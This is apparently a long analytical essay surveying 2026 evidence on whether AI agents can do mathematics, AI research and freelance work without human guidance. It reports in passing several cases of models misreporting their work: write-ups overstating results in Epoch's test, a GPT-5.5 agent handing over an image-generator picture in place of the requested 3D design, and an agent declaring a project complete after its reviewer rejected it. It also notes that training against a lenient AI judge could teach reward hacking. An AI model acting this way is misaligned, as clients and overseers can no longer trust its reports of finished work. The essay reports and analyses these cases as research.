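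Whether the ideas behind them were old or new, these results count as better use of knowledge. A theorem follows from axioms that a model already has, so perfect inference could in principle reach it without another fact, whereas Swanson's hypothesis still needed a trial. Mathematics is therefore the field most favourable to the view that AI systems are limited by how they use knowledge, and successes there are weak evidence about fields where the missing fact is an observation. If models mainly recombine old ideas, they will depend on people to keep publishing new tricks like Sauer's.

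*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found no support for the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be a matter of searching until one turns up. Among the 300 open problems that papers mention most often, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had achieved over the previous decade.

### Why a model can do so much alone in mathematics

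Mathematicians have already stated the open problems, and a program can check a proof, so a model can make thousands of attempts without a person reading the failures. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus writes each step in the proof language Lean, and when a step fails, it uses the error message to try again. It solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and people only checked the results at the end. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that a much simpler version, with only a language model and Lean's feedback, could also prove all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

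Without a formal check, people have to do more to sort good attempts from bad ones. In an earlier test on ten research problems, OpenAI had experts pick the best of several attempts, according to InfoQ (2026). OpenAI first reported six solutions, then withdrew one because of a logical flaw. Most research and paid work has no check as strict as Lean's.

People do some of the work before a model starts. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected Erdős's problems on a website and worked out the most sensible version of any ambiguous statement (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A program can't tell whether someone has stated a problem as intended. Left to Solve, a website that puts people's AI agents to work on open problems, reported more than 2,600 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Some of them were valid proofs of wrongly stated questions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly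 solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

Choosing the problem can matter as much as stating it. TheZvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, reports that after OpenAI announced that Astra had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, two older models also proved it. Perhaps nobody had asked them properly before. But by then people also knew that the problem could be solved and what the answer was. Sumner could not tell Claude as much. If the older models could search the web, they may have found the published proof.

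The zeta result is a partial exception, because Sumner asked Claude for one theorem and it produced a different one. That makes the result better evidence on Patel's question about unprompted connections than the proof of a famous conjecture is. It doesn't fully answer the question, because Goldston and Suriajaya had already pointed out the gap in print.

#### The attempts that nobody hears about

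Companies announce successes far more readily than failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, though without spending much on each. In a comment on Understanding AI in August, one writer guessed that Astra had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems that DeepMind gave it (2.5%) and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences (9%). Those rates come from older models, but they show that a list of successes can leave out many more failures.

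djbinder's analysis avoids part of this problem by starting from a list that no AI company chose. Of the 100 open problems that papers mention most, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than between 1992 and 2025. The Riemann hypothesis is also hard to dismiss as a lucky pick, because people had named it years in advance as a test for AI. Together these make it very unlikely that AI is only picking off problems that happen to suit it.

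Neither corrects for selection among the people who guide the models. Alpöge's plan looks inspired because it led to a proof, and Sumner's persistence looks wise because the second session produced a result. Other mathematicians may have given models equally promising plans, and other amateurs may have urged models on for just as long, without getting a result to announce.

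## How well AI does research and paid work without help

Most research and paid work has no automatic checker like Lean, so a person has to decide whether the result is good enough. Agents can now do most of the technical steps in such work alone, but they rarely produce something an expert would accept. Some of their failures come from missing knowledge, or from not using knowledge they have. The best-documented failures come from misjudging which question, result or flaw deserves attention, which a model can do even when it knows every relevant fact and reasons correctly.

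### Tasks of a few hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from a Russian news report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

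| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run mostly means comparing numbers with what they should be. Someone who builds a training environment has to decide what a model should learn from it, and a mistake may not show up until much later. This difference might explain part of the pattern, but agents did worst on the code that serves models, and code is among the easiest things to test. They may not have known how OpenAI's systems fit together, or they may have read the files and missed a consequence. The success rates don't show which explanation is right. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research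 tasks* adds that work can look finished but contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to hand over. If they learned what agents do well and delegated more of it, the rate would go up without any change in the models. The rate could also understate the models' improvement, since people may hand over harder tasks as their tools get better.

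Forecasts based on benchmarks had suggested that agents would manage longer tasks than they do. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) cites a trend that would have agents completing day-long tasks half the time by the end of the year. At OpenAI in October, agents still completed fewer than half of tasks lasting two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap in Google's data and attributes it to how researchers build benchmarks. A program has to be able to mark each task as a success or a failure, which favours clearly defined tasks over the messier ones common in real work.

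### Two research questions from start to finish

Testing agents on whole projects shows more about what stops them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers and had authors of those papers review what it wrote. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has drifted from what the model expects.

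Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computers for its experiments and web access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1, both clear rejections.

Engineering problems did not stop the agents, which reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted the outcome had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

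The agents also had ideas at the start. Both reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own early approaches. But the agents dropped their hypotheses after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when a quick test of its first method gave some positive results. The tables agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

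The agent's own files contained the same objection. Kirgis and colleagues had given each agent access to outside reviewing tools and a reviewing subagent that could see only the finished paper. In its final review, the subagent pointed out that six failed statistics don't rule out a seventh. It did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and the AI reviews included many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

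The agents failed even though the AI reviews had identified the fatal flaws. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had trouble setting priorities, because the reviews listed those flaws among many minor ones and the agents treated them all as similarly important. A person could have helped a great deal just by pointing to the fatal objection, which was already written down. Picking one objection out of 16 conveys only four bits, but knowing which one to pick may take years of experience.

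The AI reviewers may not have had much judgement either. Neither agent produced a good paper, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised one or would have rejected every paper.

#### Money, time and forgotten rules

Some of the agents' other mistakes look more like missing knowledge. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000, and that one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected its work again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models have learned from human text how long work takes. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours but doesn't seem to know this. Claude's early pessimism about the Riemann hypothesis may have had a similar source.

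When the researchers repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent made the opposite mistake. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and had only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It found a real dataset in which the data had drifted, but it still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution.

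Both of the original agents also exceeded a nine-page limit stated in their instructions. They may have lost the rule rather than failed to use it, because an agent on a long project has to compress its earlier text to make room for more, and a rule can drop out in the process. If that happened, better reasoning would not have recovered it.

Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had found nothing useful. Some members of the core team disclose that they had argued before the experiment that runaway self-improvement by AI is unlikely to come soon. The coauthors also disagree about whether the failures show a lack of creativity, poor judgement or fixation on an early idea. But the finding that the agents had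 the criticism and didn't act on it rests on the agents' logs and the written reviews, not on the reviewers' taste. The team released the logs for one project, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that team members spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs themselves.

### Inventing a method, and knowing one

Epoch AI set a narrower task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

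The newer models' results are close to a test of what happens when a model has the missing fact. If the older models had lacked only the idea, the newer models, which had it, should have done nearly as well as the people who invented it. They didn't, either because they couldn't carry out the method well or because what they knew of it left out details that make it work, as many of the astronomy papers left out steps. The result doesn't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't show how much knowing the method helped, because the newer models were probably better at such tasks anyway.

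Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable's abilities in frontier AI research, which is another reason its 2% is hard to interpret. Yet the same model won a contest in which Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. It made about half of that progress in the first day and used almost nine days of agent time in total.

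The contest, unlike open-ended research, has an automatic check, so an agent can try a change, count the steps and keep whatever helps. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs, and all the winning ingredients resembled published ones. Agents can get most of the way to the best human result when they have a number to improve and published work to draw on. This is good use of stored knowledge, and it suggests that Fable did poorly in Epoch's test more because it struggled to invent something than because it struggled to run experiments.

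### Deciding what is worth finding

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models in November on tasks from its own work. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

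A model that keeps a first attempt it could have improved is using its knowledge poorly, while one that has all the results but reports the wrong ones has misjudged what matters. A model's preference for its own work makes both problems harder to fix, because a model that can't tell a better version from a worse one gains little from writing several.

Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. They therefore seem to differ in something that benchmarks hardly measure, which Zvi Mowshowitz calls wisdom in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's assessment, though it is what one would expect of a model that reasons well but has poor judgment.

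Fable's remaining weaknesses are harder to name. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how the model turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console from a single prompt, apparently without any public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games. According to the post, Fable still falls well behind people in important areas, but no longer because of simple errors and hallucinations.

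#### Rigorous but not new

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports on a study in which 900 AI agents, working as scientists in 35 laboratories, produced more rigorous research than people did but introduced far fewer novel concepts and still needed human guidance. Rigour depends largely on standards that scientists have written down, so a model can learn them from text, but it cannot learn new concepts this way because by definition they have not been written down yet.

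The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. If the human work consisted of published papers, journals had already selected it partly for novelty. The shortage of new concepts could mean that the agents thought of none, or that they thought of some and dropped them after a quick, small test, as the agents in the NeurIPS experiment did with their most ambitious hypotheses.

In an example from the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, the judgement came from a person. Schwartz wrote in October 2026 that Claude had reproduced results from one of his papers in about 20 minutes, when the coding had taken him weeks, NDTV Profit reports. He also built a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. In one case, Claude produced a mathematically precise ecological model that experts considered unremarkable. A specialist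 then reframed the question and found a line of inquiry that might matter more.

Claude evidently could find links between distant fields, which Patel thought models failed to do, but it had trouble telling which links were interesting. Gwern's proposed search for connections would use a second model to judge that, and Schwartz's experience suggests that this would be the weak part of the scheme. The specialist may have supplied knowledge as well as judgement, though. An ecologist knows which questions colleagues are arguing about and which ones they settled years ago, and some of that knowledge is never published. We can't tell from Schwartz's example how much each mattered, because both would have come from the specialist.

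OpenAI's researchers make a similar distinction between ideas and execution. Infobae reports that they credited people with all the core ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea.

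This evidence consists only of people's recollections of where their ideas came from, and people are not impartial about that. Still, comparing two models released about two months apart is enough to show some change. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead of AI in ideas for long.

### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index covers paid work that often has little to do with research. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files. Human judges compare its work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

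In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects, according to Jones (2025) in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, by July 2026. The agents' setup had improved as well as the models. The newer agents could use a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, had up to 24 hours for each project and worked with a second agent that criticised their output.

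The earliest failures were often basic. *AI Bubble*, by The WinePress, quotes a list from the original paper that includes corrupt or empty files, missing parts, poor quality and inconsistencies between files. Newer models fail in ways that are harder to spot. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded and looked unprofessional. The finished ring doesn't show whether Fable didn't know how a jeweller shapes prongs, knew but didn't manage it in the software, or didn't think the client would care.

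The failure is slightly easier to diagnose in a bathroom design by GPT-5.5. The client asked for realistic pictures of the redesigned room. The agent's 3D model was crude and untextured, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered that instead. The agent evidently had a good idea of what the result should look like but lacked the skill or persistence to build it.

The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that had taken professionals longer. If agents failed mainly because small reasoning errors pile up over a long job, the rate should have fallen, as it did at OpenAI. The kind of skill a project requires seems to matter more than its length. The agents still can't transcribe music, which a trained person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Many of these failures therefore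 look like missing or poorly learned procedures, which the second view would count as gaps in what models have learned.

But the agents also overlooked flaws they could have found. The Center for AI Safety says they tended to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically. Adding the critic, which opens the files and checks them against the brief, improved the results. Since the critic is also an AI agent, the ability to notice those flaws already existed and the first agent wasn't using it.

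An AI judge can't replace a human one. The Center built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of the human judges. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overestimated how good the newest ones were. For example, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to catch the fake bathroom picture. Agents are still bad at operating that kind of software, and a judge with the same weaknesses as the worker will miss many of the same mistakes.

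### Whether judgement is a kind of knowledge

An expert's sense of what matters comes largely from experience, so people who think AI systems are limited more by missing knowledge can count poor judgement as an example of it. People who think the systems are limited more by how they use knowledge can reply that models are trained on far more papers, reviews and client complaints than any expert has read. Most of the studies above can't settle this, because they compare finished work without varying the agent's knowledge.

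The NeurIPS experiment gives some support to the first view. The agents knew the reviewers' criteria, could look up accepted papers on the web and had detailed criticism of their own drafts. If judgement consisted of facts and standards that someone could write down, the agents had most of what they needed. Either they used it badly, or they lacked the part of judgement that experts can't put into words.

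In a February test by Epoch AI, a staff member asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey results, then gave it two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. The first draft left out some of the survey questions and offered unsupported explanations for the results. The feedback fixed some problems, including missing graphs and links, but new ones appeared, and the staff member concluded that it would be easier to start again. Epoch AI attributes this partly to weak data analysis and graphing, and partly to how little Claude knew about the writer's preferences. The comments addressed particular sentences and charts, but evidently didn't give Claude a general sense of what else the writer would object to.

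## What would have to improve for AI to need less guidance

A person can help an AI system by supplying a fact, suggesting an approach or catching a mistake. The system would have to improve in a different way to do without each kind of help. Developers have made measurable progress on recall and reasoning, mostly by training models on questions whose answers a program can check. That method is much harder to apply to deciding which questions are worth asking.

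### Recalling stored facts

Better recall would save people from supplying facts that a model has already stored. One way to improve it is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers mainly use it for mathematics and code, but Ma and Hewitt (2026) tried it on trivia in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They suspected that models weren't thinking as well as they could about factual questions, because telling four models to "think step-by-step" raised their accuracy on these questions by 0.8 points on average but lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

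Ma and Hewitt trained gpt-oss-20b to think before answering trivia questions. The model got full credit for an exact answer and half credit for a longer answer that contained the exact one. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new trivia questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on questions taken from Google searches. On SimpleQA, which asks about much more obscure facts, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

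The training may not have improved the model's thinking. Its average length grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and where training corrected an answer, the model often just reached the right one sooner. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) got large gains from training even when the models did no thinking. They removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't have learned the answers from that training. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 30% to 46% on the Google questions, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 35% to 50%.

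To see where these gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question before training. If the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, training corrected the model's usual answer about half the time. If it never appeared, training corrected the usual answer only 6–13% of the time. The untrained models could usually find the same facts in 256 attempts, so training mostly made stored facts easier to recall. It didn't clearly help on SimpleQA, either because these fairly small models had not stored the facts or because they produced them too rarely for training to reward.

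Developers can also have a model write its own study material. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a document, proposes ways to study it, such as making a timeline or linking it to what the model has already learned, and writes a new text for each, which is then used for training. The table shows the percentage of questions about Wikipedia articles and about companies' financial filings that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

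| Training | Wikipedia | Company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 |
| The documents, repeated | 16 | 10 |
| Rewordings | 26 | 18 |
| Self-made questions and answers | 48 | 17 |
| Active Reading | 66 | 25 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 66 | 44 |

The Wikipedia articles were probably in the model's pre-training data, so some of the improvement may come from better recall of facts it had already stored. The experiment doesn't separate better recall from better storage.

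In all these tests, the model is asked for a particular fact, so it could do well on them and still miss that metformin is dangerous for a patient whose notes it is reading. A better test would be to find out which facts a model has encoded, then add them to the prompt for a realistic task. If these reminders no longer improved its work, the model wouldn't need a person to provide them.

### Knowing when not to trust an answer

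A model that could detect when its recall was unreliable could think for longer or look the fact up, leaving people with less to check. Thinking before every answer would take a lot of computation, as Calderon and colleagues point out. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that complicated questions benefit more from thinking, so a developer can't simply reserve it for those, and the model has to detect when its first answer may be wrong.

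Researchers often test this by checking a model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that good calibration isn't enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

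A more useful measure is how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Yona and colleagues found that published results on realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that scores 0.71 and gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining to answer, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. It would withhold about 28% if it scored 0.85, and would need to score at least 0.95 to withhold less than 5%.

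The problem is less serious for a model that can search. Of every 100 answers, the simulated model would look up about 60, including 39 that were already right. Those 39 searches would waste time and money, but the right answers wouldn't be lost. Yona and colleagues doubt that models can ever separate true answers from false ones perfectly. They propose that models express doubt whenever they would be likely to answer differently if asked again. This would help people decide which answers to check, but people would still have to do the checking.

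Recent models can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked models to match anonymous answers to their authors. GPT-4o was 86% confident on average and right 25% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol was 64% confident and right 63% of the time. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question-answering agents, Sol was at least 90% confident in nearly all its answers. Those answers averaged 98.5% confidence, and 83% were right. Developers may have taught Sol to be cautious about guessing people's ages without giving it a general sense of when it is likely to be wrong.

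Models from different companies also vary widely in how overconfident they are. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models who wrote various texts. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in only 0.3% of its answers, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time.

Models can partly tell which of their answers are wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gave models questions they had already answered and let them decline. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, they declined more often when their earlier answer had been wrong. But on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Flash declined only 29% of the questions it had answered incorrectly, so a person relying on it to flag its mistakes would miss most of them.

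Researchers could test whether models still need to be told when to think and search by comparing an agent that decides for itself with a copy that always does both. The questions should come from specialist fields and differ from those used in training. If the first agent were just as accurate while thinking and searching far less, nobody would need to tell it when to do so.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

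Better reasoning would reduce the need for people to suggest approaches and pick out the good attempts. Looped models may help, but most recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems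 that it rarely got right and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result.

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256, so pass@256 hardly distinguishes it from a model that succeeds every time. The difference matters a lot to someone who has to find the good solution among the attempts. Even if Yue and colleagues are right that the training adds nothing new, it can still remove the need for a person to sort through them.

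#### Combining skills

Critics of that conclusion have looked for skills that a model acquires only through reinforcement learning. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of functions that transform strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data had none of these effects. In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues say that the pass@k result holds only for tasks that the model already does fairly well before reinforcement learning.

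When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on single functions, the model got better at those but didn't learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where gains on individual skills did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

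*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues. Its models had the separate skills but learned nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, unless they had first been trained on worked examples of two-problem chains. The difficulty of the practice problems may explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues started with simple combinations, which a model may sometimes get right by chance. If a model never solves a longer chain, it gets no reward to learn from.

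#### Problems the untrained model almost never solves

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a puzzle that let them check every step a model took. The model had to reduce a string to a single letter using replacement rules. It had 256 tokens for each solution, too few to solve the harder puzzles one rule at a time. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 puzzles, the untrained model solved 17.5% of them and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved hard puzzles within 16 attempts.

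The model found shortcuts by merging rules. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one step. Nobody had shown it these shortcuts or rewarded it for using them. A version trained only to imitate its own successful solutions also tried shortcuts, but many were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to learning from failed attempts, because reinforcement learning makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failures than in successes.

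This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build a method that a model had almost never used. But the untrained model might have solved many of the hard puzzles with more room to write, so the new method may have shortened solutions without making new ones possible in principle. The shortcuts also depended on how pre-training had taught the basic steps.

Studies of models' internal states haven't settled the dispute. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed a model's output without changing how it represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), however, identified 13 internal features that became linked to reasoning only during training. Both findings can be true because the papers measured different things. Saying that a solution already existed in the model before this training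 also isn't very informative, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability.

To test whether models still need a person to suggest an approach, researchers could have experts write a suggestion for each of a set of new problems, show it to a model in half of its attempts, and record the result of every attempt. If the suggestions made no difference and most attempts succeeded, the model could do without both the expert and the person who picks the best answer.

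### Keeping what it learns at work

An agent that remembered what it learned on the job would save people from repeating facts and corrections. The agent can keep this knowledge in notes that it rereads, or developers can train the knowledge into the model's weights. Notes work immediately, and people can read and correct them. But the agent has to write down the right things and find them again when they matter, and everything it rereads takes up room in the prompt.

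Active Reading offers a rough comparison of the two approaches. On Wikipedia questions, the model that had studied the documents did as well as one that had not studied them but had the right document in its prompt. On company filings, where some questions require calculation as well as lookup, the model with the document scored 44%, against 25% for the model that had studied the filings. The comparison favours notes because the researchers supplied the right document, which an agent would have to find.

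To train the facts into the weights, Lin and colleagues also had to generate about 4 billion words of text from roughly 0.1% of Wikipedia, or more than half a million words per article. When they added other articles to the training, the model got much worse at the original questions. They largely solved this by changing the weights faster and mixing in more of the ordinary pre-training text, which kept the faster training from damaging other abilities. It would be hard to do all this every time a customer corrected an assistant.

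Studying documents also differs from learning from experience. *Position* (2026) argues, without presenting measurements, that language models lack the memory of specific past actions that lets people reflect later on how those actions turned out. Notes could hold such a record, so the objection applies mainly to knowledge in the weights.

A direct test would be to give an agent and a new employee the same job for several months. A supervisor would correct each mistake once, then check whether it came back weeks later in a task that looked different. Comparing the agent with a copy that had no memory would show how much the notes or training had helped. If the number of corrections the agent needed fell as quickly as the new employee's, people would no longer have to keep teaching it the same things.

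### Judging which questions and results matter

The agents in the NeurIPS experiment badly needed someone to tell them which objection was fatal. Good judgement would let them recognise it themselves. Judgement is hard to train because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. Ma and Hewitt's run used about 300,000 answers, which a program could score by comparing them with a list. The NeurIPS agents spent about $1,200 on each paper, so 300,000 such projects would cost around $360 million, plus the cost of expert review. It can also take years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

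AI reviewers are much cheaper but may reward the wrong things. A model trained to score well with a judge as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's automated one could learn to produce the flaws that the judge misses. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that measured gains depend more on weaknesses in the scoring when the scoring is less independent of the model. The survey treats models that invent their own tasks as a further stage. These models could learn from practice which problems they can solve, but practice alone wouldn't teach them which solutions people need.

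Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested one part of judgement, choosing problems within reach, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. Eight had already been solved before it gave its estimates, including five that it had described as open, and another five had faulty wording. The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the remaining 87, but it solved nine.

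The estimates were still somewhat useful for choosing problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 it had rated most promising and 5 of the other 70. Working only on those 17 would have produced almost half the solutions from a fifth of the problems. But there were so few successes, some of them on closely related conjectures, that the difference could be luck. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly finished proof. The NeurIPS agent that stopped exploring after some positive early results made a similar mistake.

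This experiment measured whether the model could tell which problems it could solve. It is harder to score whether a problem is worth solving. To test whether agents can choose worthwhile problems, researchers could give agents and people the same field and budget, let each choose a question, and have experts judge the findings two years later without knowing who produced them. Nobody should pick out the agents' best results beforehand, since that would reintroduce human judgement. If the experts rated the agents' findings as highly as the people's, agents could choose their own questions without producing less useful research.

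### Guidance that people may want to keep

People would still give AI systems some guidance even if the systems worked just as well without it. A system with perfect recall and reasoning couldn't settle whether a town should build a library or a swimming pool, because the answer depends on what the residents want. A model might predict their vote accurately, but they could still reasonably want to hold one. People's wishes also change, sometimes when they see what they asked for, so they will keep supplying facts that no model could have stored.

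People may also want someone to take responsibility for a decision. A doctor who approves every AI prescription unchanged doesn't make the prescriptions more accurate, but does give the patient someone to question and to hold accountable if something goes wrong. This protects the patient only if the doctor understands the prescription well enough to refuse it. Yona and colleagues argue that models that report their uncertainty honestly make such oversight easier, because people can see where to use their own judgement. Better self-knowledge in models would therefore be useful even where people choose to make the final decision themselves.
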